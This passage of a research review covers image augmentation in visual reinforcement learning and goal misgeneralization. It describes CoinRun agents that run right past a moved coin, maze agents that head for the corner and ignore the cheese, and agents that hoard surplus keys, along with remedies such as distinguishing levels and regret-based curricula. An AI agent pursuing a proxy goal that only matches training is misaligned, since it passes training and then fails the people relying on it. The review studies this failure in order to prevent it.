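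The consistency losses contain no reward term, so if the clean-image policy runs past a coin on a ledge, $G_\pi$ trains the agent to run past it when the colours are altered too. This is an inference from the formula, as Raileanu and colleagues did not test a misplaced coin.

### Random convolution with feature matching

Lee and colleagues arrived at a similar consistency idea before DrAC, with random convolution as the filter. They draw new weights $\phi$ for the random layer at every training iteration, so colours and textures keep changing while shapes and positions stay roughly the same. One iteration in ten, on average, uses the clean image, because training only on randomized images can make learning too hard. A feature-matching loss pulls the network's internal features $h$ for the two versions together:

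$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{policy}} + \beta\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h(f(s;\phi)) - h(s)\big\rVert^2, \qquad \beta = 0.002.$$

Their agents also see frames through the random layer while collecting data, and the update uses the same layer weights. The agent therefore learns from the same images it used to choose its actions, so the mismatch that Raileanu and colleagues found in RAD should not arise. At test time, the agent filters each frame in ten different random ways and averages the resulting action probabilities.

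Lee and colleagues first tried the filter on photographs, without reinforcement learning. They trained an image classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Brightness predicted the label in every training picture, much as the far wall predicts the coin in CoinRun. An ordinary network classified 40.3% of the test pictures correctly. Colour jitter raised this only to 43.5%, but greyscale raised it to 70.9% and random convolution to 84.4%. Augmentation worked here even though the cue fitted all the training data, because it disrupted the cue and left the animals' shapes intact.

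Agents then trained on a single CoinRun level and were tested on the same level with only the background changed. The standard PPO agent collected the coin every time with the original background and 34.6% of the time with new ones. Cutout and colour jitter raised the rate on new backgrounds to 41.9% and 43.1%, and greyscale lowered it to 26.9%. Random convolution reached 76.7%, or 78.1% with feature matching. In a larger test, agents trained on 500 levels with half of the game's visual themes and then played 1,000 levels with the other half. They succeeded 58.7% of the time with random convolution and 39.8% with cutout.

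Random convolution also beat a modest amount of visual domain randomization. In a 3D maze from DeepMind Lab, a PPO agent trained on one combination of wall and floor styles scored 55.4 in new styles, and one trained on 16 combinations scored 218.3. An agent trained on one combination with random convolution and feature matching scored 358.2. In a robotic block-lifting task, the corresponding scores were 59.2, 168.8 (with 25 combinations) and 356.8. These results are weak evidence about domain randomization on a larger scale, because a short list of textures offers less variety than a filter with endless random weights.

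In a smaller experiment, they trained agents that receive positions and speeds as numbers instead of images, and multiplied each number by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The agents then coped better with unfamiliar masses, lengths or forces when balancing a pole or hopping on one leg. Noise in the observations can thus protect somewhat against changed physics. The task itself, keeping the pole up or hopping forward, stayed the same.

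### New colours and moving backgrounds

The DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark is the standard test of how well agents handle visual change in control tasks. Researchers train an agent in an environment with a fixed appearance, then score it in versions with random colours or with natural videos playing behind the body. The table shows averages over five tasks, calculated from Hansen and colleagues' scores for each task after 500,000 frames of training.

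| Method | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| RAD (crop) | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ (shift) | 603 | 578 |
| SODA (random convolution) | 850 | 583 |
| SODA (overlay) | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA (random convolution) | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA (overlay) | 889 | 848 |

Small shifts and crops help an agent learn but protect it only partly against new scenery. Random convolution prepared agents for new colours but much less for background videos, while overlaying photographs prepared them for both. Hansen and colleagues' explanation is that a filter can improve generalization if its random settings cover the changes the agent will meet later. A photograph blended into the frame resembles a background video more closely than a colour change does.

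The SVEA experiments also used the Distracting Control Suite, where the camera position, background and colours keep changing during an episode. SVEA improved on DrQ by 42% at low distraction intensity, and its scores fell more slowly as the distractions grew. Replacing the convolutional image network with a Vision Transformer, which splits the image into patches, made augmentation even more important. On the walking task with random colours, a transformer agent scored 94 when trained with DrQ and 877 when trained with SVEA.

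These results date from 2021, and newer methods have overtaken them on the hardest version of the test, known as video hard. It uses complex videos and also removes the simulator's own sky. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) compares eleven methods on it, including its own, ACO-MoE, which pairs the controller with an adapter for its observations and updates neither at test time. Six of them show the development:

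| Method | Cartpole swing-up | Finger spin | Walker stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 168 | 54 | 278 |
| SODA | 346 | 310 | 406 |
| SVEA | 510 | 353 | 814 |
| SGQN | 599 | 710 | 870 |
| SMG | 764 | 910 | 955 |
| ACO-MoE | 845 | 490 | 971 |

ACO-MoE scores best in two of these tasks, but SMG remains far ahead on finger spin, where the agent has to keep an object spinning. In a fourth task, making a simulated cheetah run, ACO-MoE beat the best earlier method in the comparison by 71% under hard videos and 163% under hard colours.

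A later edition of the benchmark, DMC-GB2, adds tests that combine new colours with video backgrounds. *From Observations to Events* (2026) describes SADA as the state of the art among methods designed for DMC-GB2, and reports that EADream, which learns a model of its environment, slightly outperforms SADA. EADream was not built specifically for this benchmark, whereas SVEA and SADA both rely on pairs of original and augmented images. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) claims a 152% improvement on hard video backgrounds over the older methods CURL, SODA and DreamerPro, so that figure does not show how it compares with the leading methods of 2026.

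Many recent methods still build on the same filters. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) applies either random overlay or random convolution to each batch, with equal probability. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a robot controller in simulation for direct use on a real robot, using SVEA's two-part critic loss with equal weights. *VIGOR* (2026) aims for consistency in the internal representation of an agent that learns a model of its environment.

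### Unseen levels in Procgen

The Control benchmark changes only the look of the scene, while Procgen also changes the layout. Raileanu and colleagues used the standard easy setting for all 16 Procgen games, training on 200 levels for 25 million steps per game. They tested DrAC with eight image augmentations and recorded which scored best on each game's unseen levels. The scores below are averages over ten runs, and each game has its own scale.

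| Game | Best filter | PPO, unseen levels | DrAC, training levels | DrAC, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | Crop | 4.0 | 13.1 | 8.7 |
| StarPilot | Crop | 24.7 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| FruitBot | Crop | 26.7 | 29.4 | 28.2 |
| Plunder | Crop | 5.0 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Chaser | Crop | 5.0 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Dodgeball | Crop | unclear | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Heist | Crop | 2.4 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Leaper | Crop | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
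| Maze | Crop | 5.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Ninja | Colour jitter | 5.9 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Climber | Colour jitter | 5.7 | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| Miner | Colour jitter | 8.5 | 12.5 | 9.8 |
| CoinRun | Random convolution | 8.5 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Jumper | Random convolution | 5.8 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| BossFight | Flip | 7.7 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| CaveFlyer | Rotation | 5.1 | 8.2 | 6.3 |

(Raileanu and colleagues print a PPO score of 11.7 for unseen Dodgeball levels and 4.2 for training levels, which looks like a misprint. The average gain they report implies a value nearer 1.6.)

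Crop did best in nine games by this list, although they give the number as eight in their text. They found no simple rule for which filter does best in the rest. Ninja and Jumper look alike, for example, yet colour jitter did best in Ninja and random convolution in Jumper. In BossFight, flipping did better than the other filters, but the agent scored slightly lower than PPO without any filter.

The gains from augmentation vary by game. Scores on unseen levels roughly doubled in BigFish and Plunder but rose by only 0.3 points in CoinRun. In Heist, Jumper and Climber, augmented agents still did much worse on unseen levels than on the 200 they had trained on. Laskin and colleagues found almost no benefit in Jumper with 200 training levels, which they attributed to the need to handle new map layouts, which image filters do not supply.

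A poor choice of augmentation lowered scores sharply. In Laskin and colleagues' experiments, which also used 200 training levels, PPO without augmentation scored 4.3 on unseen BigFish levels. Cropping raised this to 6.7, while random convolution lowered it to 1.2 and colour jitter to 1.5. In StarPilot, random convolution cut the score from 20.3 to 11.0, whereas crop and cutout each raised it above 24. The right augmentation could help more than extra levels. With cropping, PPO scored 5.4 on BigFish after training on 100 levels, higher than its score without augmentation after training on 200.

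Some of this damage came from the learning rule. Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on Chaser, Miner and StarPilot with greyscale and random convolution. Plain augmentation (RAD) did much worse than PPO, while DrAC with the same filters matched or beat PPO. The gap between RAD and DrAC shrank when each used its best filter for every game. With PPO's score set to 100, RAD averaged 131 on unseen levels and DrAC 138, with standard deviations of about 10. Using only the policy loss gave 127, and using only the value loss gave 115.

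Choosing the best filter by its score on unseen levels also gives both methods an advantage that a designer would not have in practice. UCB-DrAC avoids this by choosing among the eight filters during training, using only the returns on training levels. Before update $t$ it picks the filter $f$ with the highest value of

$$\hat R(f) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(f)}},$$

where $\hat R(f)$ is the average return after the last ten updates with that filter, $N(f)$ is the number of times the program has used it, and $c$ is 0.1. The square root favours filters that the program has rarely tried. UCB-DrAC averaged 140 on unseen levels, as good as DrAC with the best filter chosen in advance. Cropping in every game gave 133, and choosing a filter at random for each update gave 103.

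Raileanu and colleagues also measured how much an agent's action probabilities changed when they replaced only the background of a training frame. On a scale where 0 means no change, PPO scored 0.25, RAD 0.19 and UCB-DrAC 0.16. The augmented agents depended less on the background, but it still affected their choices.

Prioritized level replay, which leaves the images unchanged, did nearly as well as augmentation. It revisits training levels from which the agent still has much to learn. On unseen levels it improved on PPO by an average of 28%, compared with 40% for the augmentation method UCB-DrAC, and combining the two methods raised the improvement to 76%. They seem to help in different ways, since augmentation varies how a level looks and level replay varies how often the agent plays it.

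### What the test levels keep from training

To tell whether a high score reveals the agent's goal, one has to look at what each test changed.

| Test | What changes after training | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Control generalization benchmark | Colours or background | Body, physics, reward |
| Distracting Control Suite | Camera position, colours, background | Body, physics, reward |
| CoinRun, one level (Lee and colleagues) | Background | The whole map, including the coin |
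| CoinRun, 500 levels (Lee and colleagues) | Themes and layouts | The coin at the right-hand end |
| DeepMind Lab maze (Lee and colleagues) | Style of walls and floors | Map and goal object |
| Block lifting (Lee and colleagues) | Style of table, floor and block | The task, with the block placed at random |
| Procgen | Seed, and so layout and looks | The generator's rules |

For the Control benchmark, Hansen and colleagues define the problem using environments that share actions, transition rules, reward and discount factor, and differ only in what the agent sees. So if the starting states also stay the same, changing the scenery cannot turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, just as filtering the image cannot.

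Procgen is a little more demanding, because the 200 training levels are only a sample. Scores fall on unseen levels partly because agents rely on visual shortcuts peculiar to that sample. However, testing on unseen levels cannot reveal whether an agent relies on a rule that the generator always follows. A coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points, so DrAC's score of 8.8 on unseen levels means that the agent collected the coin in about 88% of them. An agent with the "move right" proxy and equal skill at dodging obstacles would have scored the same.

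The structure of some tasks rules out certain proxies, with or without augmentation. In the DeepMind Lab maze, the goal object moves to a random place each time the agent collects it. In block lifting, and in Hansen and colleagues' reaching and pushing tasks, the simulator randomizes the positions of the relevant objects. An agent that always went to one spot would therefore fail during training.

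Raileanu and colleagues conclude that their agents are less sensitive to "spurious correlations between observations and rewards". Their evidence supports this only for backgrounds, in both Procgen and the control tasks with videos. The coin's fixed position is also a spurious correlation in Ding and colleagues' sense, but none of these experiments varied it.

Lee and colleagues came close to addressing this question in a modified CoinRun with gold coins to collect and silver ones to avoid. The agent learned the task with random convolution, even though this scrambles the colours that distinguish the coins, and did much better than PPO when the background changed. They explain that the agent could use other factors, such as location. It had trained on a fixed map and only the background changed for the test, so it could succeed by learning where to go, without learning which coins were gold.

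## What happens to a wrong goal when the goal object is moved during training?

Scores on standard CoinRun levels cannot show whether an agent wants the coin or the far wall, so Langosco and colleagues edited the level generator. In each of their experiments, they trained an agent on levels where a proxy goal and the intended goal roughly coincided, then tested it on levels where they did not. In CoinRun and in a maze, they also included some levels of the second kind in training and recorded how the agent's behaviour changed.

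### A coin in a random place

The CoinRun agent trained with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels of Procgen's hard setting, all with the coin in its usual place. Langosco and colleagues then tested it with the coin placed at random anywhere the character could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Agents trained with other random seeds behaved the same way.

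An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the number of coins it collects is a poor guide to its goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it. The trained agent ran past the coin to the end of the level somewhat less often than this estimate implies. Seeing the coin therefore seems to have influenced the agent slightly.

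Agents often reach the moved coin by accident. In a later paper also titled *CoinRun* (2023), a fixed-coin agent trained on the same number of levels and steps got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, the 59% success rate could be mistaken for evidence that the agent had partly learned the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, each with a larger share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. With random coins in 2% of the levels, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the work, includes the same experiment. One commenter, adamShimi, read the plot as showing that random coins in 2% of the levels cut the wrong-goal failures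 to about a third.

Placing the coin randomly makes the proxy less rewarding. This follows from how PPO works, although Langosco and colleagues did not trace the individual steps. Suppose the coin lies on a high platform a third of the way along. An agent that runs underneath it reaches the far wall and gets nothing. PPO's value estimate, which had been high near the wall, is now wrong, and it can become accurate only by taking the coin into account. In other runs the agent happens to jump into the coin, and the actions that led there get a positive advantage. A right-running agent hits a moved coin about half the time, so PPO has many such jumps to reinforce.

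The penalty for running right is nevertheless small. If such an agent misses 41% of randomly placed coins, as the one in the 2023 paper did, and coins are random in 2% of levels, it loses the reward by missing the coin in at most 0.8% of all training levels. This figure is rough because the two studies may have placed their coins differently. Under Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training can end with the proxy policy when distinguishing levels are that rare, unless it comes within about 1% of the best possible return. In this experiment, training mostly produced the intended goal anyway.

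Moving the coin during training may also make agents more likely to die or get stuck. Langosco and colleagues counted these capability failures on each agent's own training levels, so adding their rate to the rate of goal failures may not be meaningful. AdamShimi noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of randomly placed coins rose. He suggested that the agent might learn that it has to do something more complicated than run right before it is able to do it. A simpler possibility, also untested, is that a coin on a high ledge is harder to reach than one at the end of the path.

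### The same result with another algorithm

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, which the first agents lacked. They trained on almost 100 million CoinRun levels instead of 100,000. Their results are averages over ten training runs, each scored on 1,000 episodes.

Shah and colleagues' agent also learned to run to the end of the level when the coin was always there. When the coin lay in the middle of a level, the agent typically ignored it and scored poorly. They then made the coin invisible in the test levels, and the scores hardly changed. They conclude that the agent got its remaining reward by bumping into the coin on the way. In the accompanying *coinrun videos*, the agent reaches the end of the level and stays there until time runs out.

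This study did not find the small influence that the visible coin had in the first study. The two studies used different algorithms, networks and measures, so the discrepancy has several possible causes. Either way, the agent collected most of its coins by accident.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level but limited how far it could move, whereas Langosco and colleagues placed it anywhere in a small share of levels. Shah and colleagues chose a starting point, such as 80% of the way along the level, and drew the coin's horizontal position uniformly between there and the end in steps of 10%. They then lowered the coin until it landed on something solid. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in the level at test time.

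With steps of 10%, a range from 80% to 100% has only three positions, so about two thirds of the training coins lay before the end. Training therefore often made small corrections to the proxy "run to the end". But the proxy "run to the last fifth, then look for the coin" still fitted all of these levels. The agent did not learn this second proxy, or at least did not act on it.

CoinRun's design may explain this. Because the image is centred on the character, a frame from the middle of a level looks much like one from near the end, and a rule such as "when a coin is in view, go to it" works in both places. The character also has to travel through the level from left to right, so it passes close to most coins. The network could have used its memory to track how far the character had run, but a rule that depends on distance seems harder to learn than one that doesn't. This is a conjecture,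 and the maze experiment shows that small displacements don't always work so well.

### Cheese near the corner

Procgen's Maze normally puts the cheese in a random spot. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator so that the cheese always lay in the upper right corner, and trained an agent on these levels. When they returned the cheese to random spots, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

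Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region of the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16, and tested each agent on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Scores improved as the region grew. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising because the corner no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was.

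If the cheese were equally likely to be in any cell of a five-by-five region at the upper right corner of the maze, an agent that went to the exact corner and stopped there would fail in 24 levels out of 25 on average. An agent that headed for the upper right and then looked for the cheese would lose almost no reward in training, because the cheese is always nearby. It would still fail if the cheese were at the lower left. The levels with displaced cheese therefore distinguish the intended goal from "go to the corner" but not from "go to that part of the maze and search". This explanation goes beyond the published analysis, but it fits the slow improvement.

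A level that distinguishes the true goal from one proxy may not distinguish it from another, so ruling out one proxy can leave a slightly more complicated one in place. The maze agent has to choose its direction at the start, long before it gets near the cheese, so a preference for one region hurts its test performance much more than a similar preference hurts that of a CoinRun character, which runs past everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had even less success with restricted regions in their own corner maze, where ordinary domain randomization that included some such levels gave low returns at every region size.

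Langosco and colleagues also built a maze without a positional cue, in which the agent had to choose between an object's colour and its shape.

### Too many keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted Procgen's Heist to make their version of Keys and Chests, where opening a chest takes one key and only opened chests earn reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in testing.

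Half the keys are useless in testing, but the trained agent took detours to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. These detours reduced its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest that the agent may have learned it because keys occur more often than rewards. AdamShimi proposed a slightly different goal, collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. Both goals fit the training levels, but an agent pursuing either one wastes time when keys are plentiful.

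They did not report trying to repair this agent by mixing the two kinds of level, but Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in which a structural change did repair the goal. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and a monster that runs into a shielded agent disappears along with one shield. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

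Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after about 25 steps. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always still around, continued to collect shields at the expense of apples when tested on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which are long enough to include periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

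The Monster Gridworld agent's input was a 14 by 14 grid with four layers of ones and zeros marking where things were. It contained no colours, textures or backgrounds, so the wrong goal cannot have come from a visual shortcut, and a colour filter could not have corrected it. Longer episodes helped because they included states in which collecting shields was useless.

### Running through the wall

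The fixed-coin agent's behavior in CoinRun fits two goals, "run right" and "run to the wall". Langosco and colleagues distinguished them by letting the agent pass through the end wall. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or come back after passing it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through.

In PPO the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic, and in these experiments the two shared image-processing layers. To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues averaged its estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the character was just left of the wall. The critic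 and the actor had learned different proxies, one about the wall and the other about direction.

The actor and critic may have learned different proxies because they have different jobs. The critic has to predict how soon a reward will come and how likely the agent is to survive until then, and seeing the end wall helps a lot with both. The actor only has to choose a button, and "right" is correct at most steps whether or not the wall is in view. Training never separated the two proxies, because the coin that ended an episode was next to the wall. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference more generally to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. They point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

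Langosco and colleagues did not test augmentation methods such as DrAC. DrAC's consistency losses would train the network to keep both the policy's preference for moving right and the value function's preference for the wall when the colours change.

Other evidence about the critic is less clear. jbkjr and Langosco used the tools of an earlier interpretability article to see which parts of the image raised the value estimate. The coin did in ordinary levels, but generally not when it had been moved. Jacob Hilton commented on the post that the network they analysed had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which lacks the squares that encode speed. The network therefore faced two changes at once. This problem affects the earlier analysis of the network's internals but not the behaviour in the 2022 tests.

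Calling "run right" a goal also requires some justification. Langosco and colleagues checked their formal definition on routes they generated by hand in a 20 by 20 grid. For a route that led efficiently to the old goal position after the goal had moved, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that it came from a goal-directed agent. For a route that wandered at random until it hit a memorized path, the probability was 0.07. They did not do this for CoinRun, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In CoinRun, the description is based on how the agent behaves when someone moves the coin or opens the wall.

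### Varied looks and the surviving proxy

All the CoinRun agents above trained on levels that differed in more than their layout. Cobbe and colleagues report that Procgen's generators control the choice of artwork as well as the layout and the positions of objects. By default, according to the software's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, games use human-designed backgrounds, select artwork from several themes where a game has them, and don't replace the artwork with single-coloured rectangles.

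Lee and colleagues counted the themes in the original CoinRun: 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles. If the generator chooses these independently, there are 9,180 combinations. The Procgen version may have a different number. Langosco and colleagues list their training settings, including the hard mode, and mention no change to the game's appearance, so their agents very likely saw the full range of backgrounds and themes. With 34 backgrounds, each would have appeared in about 2,900 of the 100,000 training levels.

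The agents still learned the proxy goal of running right despite all of this variation. They could not rely on a particular background to find the end of the level, but running right worked with every background. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels and changed nothing else, the agents mostly went for the coin. This is the best available evidence that changing how the levels look doesn't remove a goal of this kind, but moving the reward does.

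However, all the agents in the sweep trained with varied looks. Without a comparison to agents that saw only one theme, we can't tell whether varied looks weakened the proxy a little or had no effect. The documentation's settings for plain backgrounds and a single theme would make that comparison easy to run.

Varied artwork is also only a partial substitute for filtering the image:

| Filter | Closest variation already in the training levels | What the filter would add |
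|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | Different backgrounds, ground and obstacles | A continuous range of colours, which also changes the coin |
| Random convolution | The same | New textures at every update, also for the coin |
| Overlay | Different backgrounds | Photographs blended over the whole scene |
| Shift or crop | Scenery that scrolls as the character runs | A character that is no longer exactly in the centre |

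Colour jitter and random convolution are fairly similar to varied themes. Both are supposed to make the agent's choices independent of colours and textures that are irrelevant to the task, and varied themes do the same with a smaller selection of colours and textures. Shifts and crops are less similar, since they mostly help the network learn from images, as the DrQ and RAD results showed.

Methods like DrAC and SVEA also train on matched versions of the same frame, whereas Procgen never deliberately shows the agent the same situation in two themes. An augmented agent could therefore become much less sensitive to appearance than Langosco and colleagues' agent was. This could determine whether the agent learns a proxy that depends on appearance. It should make no difference to "run right", which depends very little on appearance, by the argument from returns given earlier.

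Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in the right order, which changed each episode. It had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's image upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way, the agent skilfully followed it from one wrong sphere to the next, even though its input included the penalties it was getting. Only the second change revealed what the agent had learned to pursue. The agent's creators suggest training it with a wider range of partners, which is a structural remedy.

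### The experiment that seems to be missing

Researchers could test the claim about augmentation directly by training two agents on fixed-coin levels, one with image filters and one without, then moving the coin and comparing both agents with the invisible-coin baseline. The same could be done with the cheese in the corner of the maze. Two brief searches of arXiv turned up no such experiment, but one may well exist.

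Lee and colleagues' CoinRun tests included image filters but left the coin in its usual place. Cobbe and colleagues tested their coloured cutout on CoinRun with 500 training levels. It reduced the difference between training and test scores, but the coin was at the far right in both training and testing.

The same 2019 paper includes a second game, CoinRun-Platforms, in which several coins are scattered at random across platforms. The agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to find them all, so just running right would fail. Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents on this game to study how many levels they needed, and did not test agents trained on standard CoinRun in it. That would not have been a clean test anyway, because the levels are larger and an episode continues until the agent has collected every coin, died or run out of time.

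The evidence for moving the goal object is therefore experimental, and comes from two groups using different algorithms. The claim that filters leave the proxy in place is partly an inference, based on the finding that the proxy survived when the artwork varied and the argument that a filter doesn't change the reward any policy receives.

The inference is weakest where a filter affects how easily the network learns one cue rather than another. Random convolution changes the coin's colour at every update, which could make the coin harder to learn about and strengthen the proxy. It could also do the opposite if it makes the network rely more on shape and the coin's round outline stands out. Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin slightly influenced their agent even without any random coins in training, so a filter could strengthen or weaken that influence. The direction of the effect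 would need to be tested, and it could differ between filters.

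## How many training levels must separate the goal from its proxy?

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to make agents pursue it most of the time, but Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share except zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested smaller shares in three small maze games. They mixed levels that separate the goal from its proxy into the training data, in shares from 0.001% to 10%, and checked which goal the agents had learned.

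### Three mazes

All three games use a 13 by 13 grid in which the generator turns each cell into a wall with 25% probability. A mouse moves up, down, left or right for at most 128 steps. The agent receives a stack of 15 by 15 layers of ones and zeros that mark the walls, the mouse and the objects.

In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top-left corner in ordinary levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is on a dish at a random spot in ordinary levels, so "go to the dish" works as a proxy goal. In distinguishing levels, the cheese and dish are apart, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either one, so a mouse that goes to the dish can't reach the cheese afterwards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately made the dish conspicuous by marking its position in six identical layers and the cheese's position in only one.

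In Keys and Chests, keys are scarce in ordinary levels and plentiful in distinguishing ones. This split is approximate, since the surplus keys may lie on the way to the chests.

If $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels, the training distribution is

$$\Lambda_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Lambda_{\text{non}} + \alpha\,\Lambda_{\text{dist}},$$

where $\Lambda_{\text{non}}$ and $\Lambda_{\text{dist}}$ are the two level generators. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. The tests used only levels from $\Lambda_{\text{dist}}$.

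### What plain randomization needs

Plain domain randomization draws a fresh batch of levels from $\Lambda_\alpha$ for every update. In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents trained this way pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing levels, the highest share tested other than 100%. In Cheese on a Dish, they stopped pursuing it at about 1%.

Below these thresholds the agents were still competent. They scored well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored well on the proxy, measured for example by how often the mouse reached the dish.

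These shares amount to many levels. Each update used 32,768 steps from 256 parallel games. If every game loads one new level per update, a 200-million-step run draws about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, an agent in Cheese in the Corner would have trained on roughly 16,000 levels with the cheese out of its usual place, yet it still learned to go to the corner.

The small penalty for missing the cheese helps explain this. The best return in a maze is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $d$ is the shortest distance to the cheese and $\gamma$ is 0.999, so reaching cheese 20 steps away gives a return of at most 0.98. When 1% of levels are distinguishing, always missing the displaced cheese lowers the average return by about as much as taking ten extra steps in every level. PPO training does not involve comparing finished agents in this way, so the arithmetic only shows how weak the pressure against the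 proxy is.

### Why the thresholds differ

Part of the difference comes from how easily the network can pick up each cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of layers that marked the dish. When the dish had one layer, like the cheese, even plain randomization was fairly robust with a small share of levels that separated the goal from its proxy. Extra layers added no new information, but they made plain randomization much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish.

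Repeating the dish's position changes only the observation, yet it changed how many distinguishing levels the agent needed, which qualifies the argument that altering images cannot repair a wrong goal. A filter that made a proxy's cue harder to read might therefore reduce the number needed, as long as training includes some distinguishing levels. Nobody seems to have tested this with ordinary image augmentation.

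Longer training also lowered the threshold a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained on 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At smaller shares, plain randomization did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods described below did after 200 million. The lower threshold fits Theorem 1, since more training should bring the agent closer to the best return and so leave it less room to pursue the proxy.

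The order in which an agent learns things may matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object in a maze, then retrained many of them to reach another. They then tested which of two objects each agent reached first. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two target objects shared a feature, the agents also valued the new object's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. An agent that meets mostly ordinary levels probably learns the proxy early, which could slow its learning about the cheese. This connection is a conjecture, because Brown and Young trained in separate stages and did not mix rare levels into a single run.

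Comparing the mazes with CoinRun is harder because the games differ in many ways. A CoinRun agent often hits a moved coin by accident, whereas a mouse heading for the corner finds displaced cheese only if it lies on the mouse's route. This could explain why 2% was enough in CoinRun and 1% was too little in Cheese in the Corner, but no experiment has isolated this difference.

The studies also measured success differently. Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported average return. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization does not specify how low the reward must be to count. Any threshold therefore depends on the cutoff chosen, and 2% and 10% are best read as rough orders of magnitude for particular games.

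### Choosing levels by regret

Designers who know the proxy can generate more levels that expose it. Those who do not know it need another way to find such levels among millions of ordinary ones. Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods that automatically adapt the distribution of levels to the agent during training (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) presents it as a game between the agent, called the student, and a teacher that picks levels to maximize some score. Domain randomization is the special case in which every level has the same score, so the teacher picks at random.

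Abdel Sadek and colleagues score levels by regret. An agent that ignores displaced cheese has a regret close to 1 in a level where the cheese is easy to reach, and close to 0 when the cheese is in the corner. A teacher that favors high regret will therefore select distinguishing levels for as long as the agent pursues the proxy, and nobody has to specify the proxy in advance.

Theorem 2 describes the ideal outcome. The worst-case regret of a policy is its regret against the most unfavourable selection of levels. Suppose that training ends with a policy $\pi$ whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. Then for any distribution of levels $\Lambda$ that the agent may face later,

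$$V(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon .$$

An agent that can see the whole level can in principle play every level optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The regret of $\pi$ is then at most $\varepsilon$ in every level. Its average regret over $\Lambda$ is therefore also at most $\varepsilon$, which means its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

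This result does not depend on the share $\alpha$. In the earlier example, a proxy policy averaged 0.99 because only 100 of 10,000 training levels exposed it. A regret-maximizing teacher would give the policy only those 100 levels, where its regret would be 1. If the teacher finds only levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the worst case, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon+\eta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every possible distribution of levels must be within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret.

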